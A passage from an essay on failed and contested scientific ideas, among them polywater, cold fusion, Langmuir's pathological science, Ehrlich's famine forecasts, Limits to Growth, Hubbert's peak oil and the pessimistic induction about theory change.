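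Better instruments solved that problem. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs found large amounts of sodium and other contaminants in their samples. Rousseau then tested sweat wrung from his shirt after a game of handball, and its spectrum matched that of polywater. Manning and colleagues found a different contaminant in their own samples, which were mainly a solution of silicic acid. Deryagin conceded in 1973. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reports that his group had found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples.

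### Heat without neutrons

On 23 March 1989 the University of Utah held a press conference for two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons. They had passed a current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. The deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. They used the cell's temperature to estimate how much heat it gave off, subtracted the electrical energy they had put in, and found heat left over. They thought this was more than any chemical reaction could produce and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

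Measuring heat this way is difficult. The current splits some of the heavy water into gas, so the experimenter has to assume how much energy leaves with the gas and how much returns as heat when the gases recombine inside the cell. Temperature can also vary within a badly stirred cell. Their first paper did not report results from an identical cell filled with ordinary water, which would have been the natural comparison.

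The radiation was a much bigger problem. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron about half the time, and each fusion releases about 3.65 million electronvolts on average, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat therefore requires:

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 trillion fusions a second, and so about 900 billion neutrons a second

A cell that produced even one watt of heat by known fusion reactions would probably give a lethal dose of radiation to anyone who stood next to it for an hour. Pons and Fleischmann estimated that their cell emitted about 40,000 neutrons a second, some 20 million times too few to account for one watt. They acknowledged the gap and attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. Physicists at MIT soon argued that even these few neutrons were doubtful, because the gamma-ray peak that Pons and Fleischmann had presented as evidence for them had the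 wrong shape.

Many other laboratories built cells within days. In April a group at Texas A&M reported excess heat and a group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim within days, after finding that its neutron detector responded to warmth. New Energy Times, which is sympathetic to cold fusion, lists MIT, Caltech, Britain's Harwell laboratory and a Yale team at Brookhaven among those who never saw a positive result. It argues that a failed replication may only mean that some unknown condition was missing. That could explain why some laboratories found no excess heat, but it doesn't explain how the successful cells could produce so much heat and so few neutrons.

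A panel appointed by the US Energy Department reported in November 1989 that the evidence for cold fusion as a new nuclear process was not persuasive. It recommended against a special research programme but thought modest funding for a few careful experiments was reasonable. In 2004 the department asked 18 reviewers to reassess the evidence. They split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess heat was convincing, but about two-thirds were not convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions. The overall conclusion was much the same as in 1989.

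By then most scientists had lost interest. *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) counted the publications on polywater and cold fusion by year.

| Year of the boom | Polywater (from 1969) | Cold fusion (from 1989) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 246 |
| Second | 132 | 320 |
| Third | 129 | 177 |
| Fourth | 56 | 96 |
| Fifth | 13 | 96 |
| Sixth | 5 | 65 |

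These totals include papers by critics, so they measure attention rather than belief. Elton and Spencer (2020), in *Pathological Water Science*, give a higher figure for polywater, more than 500 publications between 1963 and 1974. Ackermann notes that high-temperature superconductivity, a real discovery of the 1980s, also caused a sudden boom, so a boom is weak evidence of whether an idea is true.

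Polywater disappeared from the journals after 1974, whereas cold fusion still had 20 publications in 2001. The most likely reason for the difference is that chemists found out what polywater was. Nobody has found one mistake that explains all the reports of excess heat from cold fusion, so supporters can still hope that one of them is right.

### Fusion in metals since 2019

Google spent about $10 million on a new investigation of cold fusion, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative*. The scientists thought their predecessors might have dismissed the subject too early. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019), Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues reported that they had found no evidence of the effect, but they did not regard the matter as closed. In the 1990s Michael McKubre's group at SRI International had detected excess heat only when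 the palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen. Berlinguette is quoted in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* as saying that this state is hard to keep steady long enough for reliable measurements.

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published a positive result in *Nature*, but for a different claim. Their machine fires deuterium ions at a palladium target, which by itself causes some fusion. *The Thunderbird Reactor*, his account of the work, says that neutron production rose by 15% when an electrochemical cell loaded extra deuterium into the metal. The machine uses far more energy than it produces (Physics World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025). Neutrons are much easier to detect than the heat of fusion. A good detector could easily measure a thousand neutrons a second, but the fusion that produced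 them would release only about a billionth of a watt.

Some later work suggests that metals can increase fusion rates by larger factors. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, and they fuse only when they tunnel through the repulsion. Electrons in a metal partly screen it, which has roughly the same effect as making the nuclei collide with more energy. If E is the collision energy in thousands of electronvolts, the chance of tunnelling is roughly proportional to:

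exp(−31.4 / √E)

*Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) cites screening energies from 100 electronvolts in a metal without defects to 500 in zirconium containing a little oxygen. The formula implies that, for collisions at 1,000 electronvolts, the smaller value would make fusion about 4 times as likely and the larger one about 300 times. At 10,000 electronvolts, even the larger value would make fusion only about 25% more likely. Screening may not be the whole explanation, because both this paper and *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (2025), which found higher yields in palladium and titanium, discuss a possible nuclear resonance at low energy.

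Berkeley Lab (2026) is advertising a fusion method that needs no accelerator. Alpha particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in a metal loaded with deuterium, which gives off neutrons and protons with the usual energies. This happens near room temperature, so the idea of "cold fusion" would have some claim to be right if the term meant only that. But Pons and Fleischmann claimed watts of heat with almost no radiation, and these results do not support that claim.

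### Langmuir's symptoms

In a 1953 talk on "the science of things that aren't so", the Nobel laureate chemist Irving Langmuir listed six symptoms of research in which honest scientists fool themselves, and he used N-rays as one example. The transcript was published as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968). Cold fusion came later, and an article published by the Center for Inquiry (1993) calls it a textbook case.

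One way to check the list is to apply it to a discovery that held up, such as birds' magnetic sense. Robins become disoriented if the magnetic field is about a quarter stronger or weaker than they are used to, so a stronger cause does not produce a stronger effect. Individual birds' headings also vary so much that researchers need many measurements to find the average direction.

| Langmuir's symptom | N-rays | Polywater | Cold fusion | Birds' magnetic sense |
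|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is barely detectable, and more of it has no more effect | Yes: ten bricks did no better than one | No | No | Yes |
| The effect is near the limit of detection, or needs many measurements | Yes | Partly: the samples were tiny | Yes for neutrons, no for heat | Yes |
| Claims of great accuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | It seemed so to Weismann |
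| Excuses made up on the spot | Yes: fatigue | Some | Some: badly prepared palladium | No clear case |
| Support rises to about half, then fades | Yes, by Langmuir's account | Roughly | No: most physicists were never convinced | No: support grew |

Birds' magnetic sense has about as many of Langmuir's symptoms as polywater or cold fusion. Langmuir chose his examples because he already knew they were false, and he did not check how often true discoveries have the same features, so we can't use his list to judge how strongly a symptom counts against a claim. The last symptom, that support eventually fades, can't be checked while a dispute is going on.

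Columbia University's *Toward a general theory of pathological science* also warns that researchers often go wrong when they enter a new field without learning enough about it. It suggests that Pons and Fleischmann could have avoided much embarrassment by consulting physicists. But Wegener, a meteorologist, was also working outside his field when he correctly argued that continents move.

Strange theories can also grow up around a real effect. When the polymer Nafion is placed in water containing tiny plastic beads, the beads move away from its surface and leave a clear zone. At least ten laboratories have observed this. Gerald Pollack, whose laboratory discovered the effect, thinks the zone contains a "fourth phase" of water with a structure much like polywater's. Elton and Spencer think several of Langmuir's symptoms apply to the research that followed, but they accept that the zone is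 real and explain it by a difference in acidity near the surface. Anyone who dismissed the whole subject because of those symptoms would have rejected a real observation.

Blind tests are more informative than the symptoms, though one success isn't enough. Langmuir describes a method that Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed could detect elements in extremely dilute solutions. Hundreds of papers appeared, and Allison announced several new elements. After the American Chemical Society had stopped accepting papers on the method, Allison's colleagues gave him twenty or thirty secretly labelled solutions, and he identified all of them. The society published that result, but the method produced no lasting results. The chemist Wendell Latimer, who had used it to report a new form of hydrogen, later said he could never repeat his own experiments. By contrast, biologists in other laboratories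 did find the magnetic sense in other species of birds.

### Were they ever mainstream?

None of the three ideas became established, but an idea also counts as mainstream if specialists treat it as a serious possibility. Polywater met that standard in 1969 and 1970, when Lippincott's spectra impressed some sceptics and the Pentagon funded research. N-rays met it in France, where Blondlot received a gold medal, but hardly anywhere else. Cold fusion met it for a few weeks at most.

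Polywater is also the only one of the three that started as a fringe idea. Specialists outside the Soviet Union ignored it for several years before they took it up. Blondlot, Pons and Fleischmann were respected scientists whose colleagues took them seriously at once, and their ideas became fringe afterwards. A strict count of fringe ideas that became mainstream should therefore include polywater but not the other two.

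The failure rate depends heavily on whether short-lived enthusiasms count as ideas that became mainstream. Suppose the sample starts with four vindicated ideas (the ulcer bacterium, the Scabland flood, continental drift and Semmelweis's handwashing) and two failures (eugenics and lobotomy). Adding N-rays, polywater and cold fusion as failures raises the failure rate from 33% to 56%.

| Short-lived ideas included | Failures | Failure rate |
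|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Polywater only | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| All three | 5 of 9 | 56% |

Historians remember all nine cases because they were unusual, so these percentages are not estimates of the real rate. They do show how much the answer depends on how long an idea must be accepted before it counts as mainstream. Including ideas that caused only a year or two of excitement would add more failures from Langmuir's talk.

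### Cheap tests and short lives

Wood took about three hours to show that N-rays did not exist. Belief in polywater lasted longer, mainly because chemists had too little of it to analyse. Cold fusion cells were cheap enough that dozens of laboratories tried one in the first month. In all three cases, sceptics could do the experiment themselves.

How long false ideas last affects how many a field accepts at any one time. The average number is the rate at which the field accepts false ideas multiplied by the average time each one lasts. Suppose two fields each accept one false idea every ten years. If these ideas last two years in the first field and forty in the second, the first field has 0.2 false ideas in circulation on average and the second has 4. An accepted idea picked at random is therefore far more likely to be false in the second field, even though both fields accept false ideas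 at the same rate.

An idea that has survived ten years in a field with easy, decisive tests deserves a good deal of trust. Ten years of acceptance was much weaker evidence for eugenics, whose claims about later generations took decades to check, and it is weaker evidence for claims about future AI that nobody can easily test. The quick rejection of polywater is good evidence that chemists catch their mistakes about small samples of liquid, but it isn't much evidence of how quickly other fields catch theirs.

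Even an easy test may not settle a question if researchers don't agree on what they are testing. People have said since Aristotle that hot water can freeze faster than cold, and anyone with a freezer can try it. Elton and Spencer found that dozens of papers between 1970 and 1990 reported the effect, but the experiments used different water, different cooling methods and slightly different criteria for confirming or refuting it, and apparently none tried to repeat an earlier one. In 2010 James Brownridge sealed pure water in glass vials and hung them by threads in a vacuum, so that they all cooled in the same way. Hot water sometimes froze first, but only when the cold water stayed liquid further below its freezing point than the hot water did, which depended on tiny irregularities in the vial. Two years later the Royal Society of Chemistry held a competition to explain the effect, and the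 winner offered four possible causes.

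## Warnings of resource exhaustion, from Limits to Growth to peak oil

The only full test of a warning that the world will run out of food or metals is to wait, whereas Robert Wood could disprove N-rays in a few hours. Waiting settles the matter only if the warning included a date. Several scientists gave dates in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and most of those dates have passed. This section examines what they claimed and how much of it failed, because critics of concern about AI often cite these warnings as a precedent.

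### The famines Ehrlich expected

The best-known warning came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had mostly studied butterflies. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now."

The populations of most poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years, and Ehrlich thought their food production had been falling behind since about 1958. In 1966, after bad harvests, the world had 2% less food per person, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. American surpluses were gone, so the country could not cover a much larger shortfall. Ehrlich wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come by the early 1980s at the latest, and that most of the evidence so far supported them.

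David Brower, the director of the Sierra Club, recalled in the book's foreword that in the late 1950s it had seemed "heretical" to call population growth a menace. Within a few years, audiences complained if he forgot to mention it. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, the book sold more than 2 million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

Specialists in farming were less convinced. Ehrlich himself mentioned that some of them, especially at the US Department of Agriculture, had moved from pessimism to limited optimism after the good harvest of 1967. His many scientific honours don't show that agronomists agreed with him. He received the Crafoord Prize, for example, for research on the survival of fragmented populations, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026).

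The famines Ehrlich forecast did not happen. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts deaths in great famines at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970, and at fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. These totals leave out famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people. The foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) also warns that methods for estimating African famine deaths in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s were often no better than those used a century earlier. But even if all 9 million deaths had occurred in the 1970s, the true number would have to be more than twenty times higher for Ehrlich's forecast to be correct.

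Ehrlich also counted deaths from everyday malnutrition, which famine statistics leave out. The world's death rate covers every cause, so it is a fairer test of that part of his forecast. He predicted that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the death rate, but it has fallen by more than a third since 1968.

His critics also exaggerate a little. The science writer Matt Ridley, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), cites a 99% fall in the rate of famine deaths between the 1960s and the 2010s. Starting from the 1960s makes the fall look larger, because that decade includes much of the famine that killed about 30 million people after China's Great Leap Forward. Famine deaths have also risen again in the past few years.

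India was Ehrlich's main example. He quoted one expert who could not see how the country would feed 200 million more people by 1980. A second expert thought India's grain harvest, then about 95 million tons, had peaked for the time being, and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. The harvest was 94 million tons in 1968–69, but it reached 108 million in 1970–71 and about 130 million in 1980–81. By then India had some 170 million more people and was growing about as much grain per person as before.

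Ehrlich knew about the new wheat and rice varieties that made this possible. He called them hopeful signs, but thought it was too early to judge them. He was also roughly right that population would double in about 37 years; it took about 43. But he wrongly assumed that food production could not double as well.

He was also wrong about the usual cause of famine. Bangladesh had a severe famine in 1974 although food production did not fall significantly. In one explanation described in Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013), floods led people to expect a shortage, so traders and households bought up rice and the price rose beyond what the poor could pay. Most of the deadliest famines of the twentieth century came from war or the policies of dictatorships. A larger population can make such a famine worse, but comparing population with food production would not have predicted it.

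Population growth also slowed. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on the historian's blog ACOUP, points out that rapid population growth is a phase, because death rates drop first and birth rates follow. So far each society has gone through this once. Ehrlich described the same transition in rich countries but did not expect it to reach poor ones in time.

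### A model of the whole world

Ehrlich reasoned from trends and experts' opinions. The Club of Rome, an informal group of businessmen, scientists and officials, wanted something more systematic and turned to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described the results of the team's computer model, World3.

World3 tracks several stocks, including people, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Births add to the population and deaths reduce it. Investment likewise adds to industrial capital and wear reduces it, but nothing in the model adds to the stock of nonrenewable resources.

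The stocks affect one another through feedback loops. More factories produce more output, and industry invests some of that output in still more factories. But more factories also use up more resources, and as the best ores run out, industry has to devote more of its capital to mining. In World3, mining takes 5% of industry's capital while at least 60% of the original resources remain, 10% when half remain, and 50% when 30% remain. Eventually industry can no longer replace its worn-out machines. Output falls, food production and health services fall with it, and deaths rise.

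This happens in the "standard run", which starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. When the team doubled the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. They added abundant nuclear power, recycling, pollution controls, higher crop yields and better birth control, and growth still ended before 2100. The model settled into a steady state only when they made births equal deaths and investment equal the wear on capital from 1975, and delaying those policies until 2000 was too late.

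Each of these runs is a scenario, which describes what would happen under certain assumptions, rather than a forecast of what will happen. A scenario is much harder to refute than a forecast because it fails only if its assumptions hold and the result doesn't follow. Meadows and her colleagues wrote that their graphs showed tendencies and were not exact predictions for any year. But they also concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years and probably then decline suddenly. The publisher was less careful, describing a ruined planet on the jacket and adding, "This is the world that the computer forecasts."

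Ehrlich also blurred the distinction between scenarios and predictions. He offered three scenarios, the most optimistic of which had up to half a billion people starving, and called them "just possibilities, not predictions." But in the next sentence he wrote that they described the kinds of disasters that would occur.

### How growth shortens a supply

The most influential argument in *The Limits to Growth* needs no computer. Suppose a mineral would last s years at today's rate of use, and that use grows at a rate r. If people use an amount C in the first year, the total they have used after T years is C(eʳᵀ − 1)/r. The supply, which is sC, runs out when the two are equal:

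sC = C(eʳᵀ − 1)/r, so T = ln(rs + 1)/r

If consumption grows 3% a year, a mineral supply that would last 100 years at the current rate of use lasts ln(4)/0.03, or about 46 years. Five times that supply would last only about 92 years, because by then people would be using the mineral much faster. Meadows and colleagues applied this calculation to the reserves known in 1970.

| Metal | Years at 1970 rate of use | Years if use keeps growing | Years with growth and five times the reserves |
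|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Tungsten | 40 | 28 | 72 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 |

The book explains that the real availability of a metal depends on ore grades, prices, new technology and substitutes. Critics often read the middle column as a list of failed predictions, including that zinc would run out in 1988, which is unfair given this explanation. When the team included these factors in a more detailed model, chromium lasted 125 years instead of 95. The team concluded that most important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly a century later, in about 2072, if use kept growing as they projected.

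The formula is correct, but the result depends heavily on r, the annual growth rate of use. If use falls by 1% a year (r = −0.01), a 100-year supply never runs out, because use shrinks as fast as the remaining supply. The size of the supply matters less than whether demand keeps growing.

### Why reserves are not a fixed stock

A mineral's reserves are the known deposits that companies could extract at a profit with current technology and prices. They are closer to a shop's stock than to the total amount in the Earth's crust. Mining companies have little reason to pay for exploration when they already have enough ore for the next few decades, so it is normal for reserves to be large enough to last only 30 or 40 years. If the price rises, companies look for more, and known deposits of poorer ore become worth mining.

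Copper reserves, for example, were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since dug up more than twice that amount, and the US Geological Survey estimates remaining reserves at nearly a billion tonnes. These would last about 43 years at the present rate of use, compared with 36 years for the 1970 reserves at the 1970 rate. Repeating the 1972 calculation today, with use growing at its average rate since then of about 2.5% a year, gives 29 years, compared with 21 in the original.

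Oil reserves have grown in the same way, although the official figures are less trustworthy. Several members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised their stated reserves sharply in the 1980s, when a country with larger reserves could claim a larger production quota.

The crust still contains a finite amount of copper, and poorer ores take more energy to process and leave more waste. But we can infer very little from the known reserve about when supply will reach its limit, yet the table uses that figure, or five times it, as the total supply.

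### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if they cost less. All five were cheaper. Ehrlich's side paid $576.07, according to Genetic Literacy Project, which means the $1,000 basket had lost 58% of its value.

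The choice of decade helped Simon a good deal. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and in 1985 a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that when economists applied the bet's terms to every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, they found that Ehrlich would have won roughly 60% of the time. He would have done especially well in the 2000s, when China was buying enormous quantities of metal.

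Simon's win was therefore rather weak evidence. No important metal ran out in the twentieth century, yet Ehrlich's side would have lost only about 40% of the bets. Suppose, to invent a number, that it would have lost 20% if metals had been running out. Simon's win was then twice as probable if he was right about scarcity as if Ehrlich was. Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 1980 should have given Ehrlich's a probability of one in three in 1990. The growth of copper reserves over half a century is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on when someone happened to make a bet.

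### Comparing World3 with the data

Several researchers have checked whether the world has followed World3's projections. Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared three of its scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. In 2008 he reported that the standard run, which ends in collapse, fitted best.

In 2020 Herrington repeated the comparison with a 1992 recalibration of the model (Herrington 2022). She found the closest fit with two other scenarios. One has twice the resources of the standard run and collapses because of pollution. The other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit recent data. Most of the peaks became higher and came a few years later, but the model's industrial output still began to fall in the 2020s.

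These results are weak evidence that a collapse is coming. In nearly all the scenarios, population, food and industry grow until about 2020, and the big differences come afterwards. A good match with decades of growth is therefore about as probable whether or not a collapse follows, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. Only one of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios includes a collapse.

Refitting the model doesn't solve this problem, because the collapse depends on how large the resource stock is and how steeply costs rise as it shrinks. Nobody can measure either during the growth phase. Nebel and his colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, warning that the relationships in the model would probably change after a peak, so the downward part of each curve means little.

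Economists criticized the assumptions from the start. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex reran World3 with resource availability and pollution control improving by 1 or 2% a year, and the collapse did not happen. Meadows and her colleagues had mostly allowed technology to improve in single steps, such as a doubling of resources. Exponential growth will overtake any single step, but it may never overtake exponential improvement. Their defenders can rightly reply that nobody guarantees such improvement for a century, so the dispute is about the future of technology, which World3 takes as an input.

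Some of the book's numbers held up reasonably well. It projected that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach about 380 parts per million by 2000, and the measured figure was about 370. It expected 7 billion people by the same year, when there were about 6.1 billion. It is too early to judge its main warning, of a decline at some point before 2100. Greenhouse gases seem a more plausible route to serious harm than a shortage of copper, partly because mining companies profit from finding more ore, but nobody automatically profits from keeping carbon dioxide out of the air. If industrial output is still growing steadily in the late 2030s, the versions of the model fitted by Turner and by Nebel and colleagues will have failed.

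### Hubbert's curve

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Most of the industry thought he was far too pessimistic, but his forecast went on to look correct for decades.

Hubbert started from the fact that production of a finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under the production curve is the total amount that people ever extract. He drew his first curves by hand, but later used the logistic formula. If U is the total recoverable oil and Q is the amount extracted so far, annual production P is:

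P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Early on, Q is small and production grows at a rate of about k, as the industry finds more fields and builds more wells. Later the term in brackets shrinks, because less oil is left. Production peaks at a rate of kU/4, when the industry has extracted half of U. Hubbert used two estimates of U for the 48 contiguous states. With 150 billion barrels the peak came in about 1965, and with 200 billion it came in about 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years, for much the same reason that five times as much of a metal doesn't last five times as long.

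US production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. Hubbert had the date right, though the peak was about a sixth higher than he had predicted. By 2008 production had fallen to 5 million barrels a day. Anyone listing dissenters who had been proved right would have had good reason in 2005 to include him.

Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, and began to extract oil from previously unusable shale. US production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The states in Hubbert's forecast have now produced more than 200 billion barrels, his higher estimate of everything they would ever produce. He had made the same mistake as the people who treated copper reserves as fixed. His formula works only if U is constant, but U depends on technology and price.

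His world forecast was less accurate. He expected global production to peak in about 2000 at some 34 million barrels a day, but the world was producing roughly twice that by then, and in 2024 it produced about 103 million barrels a day of oil and other liquid fuels. The petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived the idea in *Scientific American* in 1998, predicting that conventional oil would start to decline before 2010. They may have been right on this narrower claim, since the International Energy Agency reported in 2018 that output of conventional crude had peaked ten years earlier. But the feared shortage did not follow, because shale and other sources made up the difference.

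Today "peak oil" usually means a peak in demand, caused by a switch to electric cars and other alternatives. Forecasters disagree about that too. In June 2025 the International Energy Agency expected demand to level off at around 105 or 106 million barrels a day by the end of the decade. In November it also published a scenario in which governments add no new policies and demand reaches 113 million by 2050. BP's main scenario that year put the peak at about 2030, while OPEC, whose members sell oil, expected demand of 123 million barrels a day in 2050 and no peak.

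A peak in demand would not vindicate Hubbert, because he argued that producers would be unable to supply more. As ACOUP remarks, the world may never run out of oil, because at some point extracting it won't be worth anyone's time.

### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

People who defend failed warnings often argue that everyone listened and so prevented the disaster. This is sometimes true, but the defence needs evidence that somebody acted because of the warning and that the action prevented the harm.

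Ehrlich's famine forecast can't be defended as a warning that prevented the disaster it predicted. He wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did, so he would have been wrong even if an emergency programme had prevented the famines. The timing doesn't fit either, because the agronomist Norman Borlaug had been breeding better wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India imported thousands of tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before *The Population Bomb* came out. Older, more modest worries about hunger deserve some credit, because they led foundations and governments to pay for this research.

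The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025). He argues that the warnings of the 1970s changed almost nothing, because population and economic output both kept growing. This seems right for *The Limits to Growth*, which said that growth itself had to stop. Growth continued, so the warning is either wrong or not yet due, and nobody prevented the disaster by following the book's advice.

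Fear of overpopulation did affect policy, though, sometimes with terrible results. Ehrlich called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials sterilized about 8 million people, many of them under pressure or by force. Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) criticises a scientific journal for publishing a tribute that left out his support for coercive sterilization in India.

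Ehrlich's share of the blame is hard to determine. India had run an official birth control programme since 1951, and he reported in his book that Indians were already discussing compulsory sterilization for fathers of three or more children. Birth rates fell steeply in many countries that never used force, so coercion was probably unnecessary even for its stated purpose.

These policies undermine an argument in the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich compared his proposal to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safest to believe in God because a believer who is wrong loses nothing. If he was right, Ehrlich wrote, "we will save the world," and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed and happier. This leaves out the harm to people whom governments sterilized against their will to prevent a famine that was not coming. His argument would have been reasonable if the only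 response to the warning had been to grow more food and hand out contraceptives.

The defence is weak for metals because nobody needed the warning. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which is enough to make mining companies open new mines and telephone companies switch to glass fibre. Boudry's complaint that World3 ignored prices is mostly fair, although Meadows and her colleagues included costs and substitution in their separate study of chromium.

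Among these warnings, those about oil offer the best case that a forecast failed because people acted on it. After the oil embargo of 1973, the US government set fuel economy standards for cars. Fear of running short of natural gas also led it to fund research on shale from the late 1970s and to give tax credits for unconventional gas from 1980. That work produced some of the techniques that later proved Hubbert wrong. But the embargo and high prices did more to prompt these measures than any forecast did, and private companies did much of the remaining development when oil became expensive again in the 2000s. Hubbert's forecast was also wrong on its own terms, because the oil was already in the shale when he made it.

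The response to the thinning of the ozone layer provides better evidence, because the people who acted cited a warning, did what it recommended, and could measure the result. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Scientists then measured the loss, including a large seasonal hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases under the Montreal Protocol. The concentration of the gases began to fall, and the ozone layer has started to recover.

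## How often accepted theories are later abandoned

Most of the ideas described so far are famous because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often accepted ideas fail. Several people have tried to estimate the rate, and their figures range from about 1% to about 86%, mainly because they counted different things.

### Laudan's list

The highest figure comes from the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's theories will probably fail because past ones did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes an early version from Tolstoy, who wrote in 1893 that later generations would regard some of the science of his day much as his own generation regarded medieval scholasticism.

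The modern argument owes most to the philosopher Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan was arguing against scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are probably at least roughly true, since the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. He listed about a dozen theories that had worked well in their day but were false, including phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off), caloric (heat as a fluid), the ether that supposedly carried light waves, and the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids. He added that for every highly successful past theory that described real things, one could find half a dozen successful theories that did not, which works out to a failure rate of 86%.

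Laudan did not get this ratio by counting. He wrote that a proper test would need "extensive sifting of the historical record", which he could not do in the paper. He also chose each theory because it had succeeded and then failed, so his list has the same selection bias as a list of fringe scientists who were proved right. A few successful but false theories are enough for his own purpose, which was to show that success does not guarantee truth. But others have used his work to forecast how often current theories will fail, and that requires a measured failure rate.

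Even with a better sample, it would be hard to say which theories failed. The physicist Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects, and thought light was a vibration of the ether. Physicists later rejected the ether but kept the equations. Like Wegener's theory of drift, Fresnel's theory can count as a failure or a success, depending on which part one judges.

A high failure rate in the past also need not carry over to the present. The philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out that it may only mean that true theories used to be rare. Suppose all true theories and 5% of false ones are successful, and 1 theory in 50 is true. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones are successful, so 71% of the successful theories are false. Now suppose scientists improve and 1 theory in 5 is true, while success remains just as good a test of truth. Then 200 true theories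 and 40 false ones are successful, so only 17% of the successful theories are false.

In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff makes a different objection. Rival theories of the same thing exclude one another, so each failure leaves fewer candidates and makes the remaining ones more likely. But the true theory may not be among the candidates, and Ruhmkorff models this possibility with a leaky urn. The urn starts with 99 white balls, which stand for false theories, and one red ball, which stands for the true one. There is a 10% chance that the red ball fell out before anyone drew. After 99 white draws, the chance that it fell out has risen to 92%. The chance that the next draw is red is then only 8%, though that is about nine times what it was on the first draw. A long run of failures can therefore make the next theory more likely to be true than any of its predecessors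 was, but still probably false. How pessimistic to be depends on the initial chance that the true theory is missing, which has to be guessed.

### Mizrahi's random samples

Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, tried to replace the hand-picked list with a random one. He searched for the word "theory" in Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and in its companion to the history of modern science. He found 124 instances and drew 40 at random. For a later paper, *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he left out the biology dictionary and also searched for "entity" and "posit" (something a theory assumes to exist). This gave 1,046 entries, from which he again drew 40.

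| Mizrahi's verdict | 2013 sample | Later sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 29 (72.5%) | 32 (80%) |
| Abandoned | 6 (15%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Debated | 5 (12.5%) | 5 (12.5%) |

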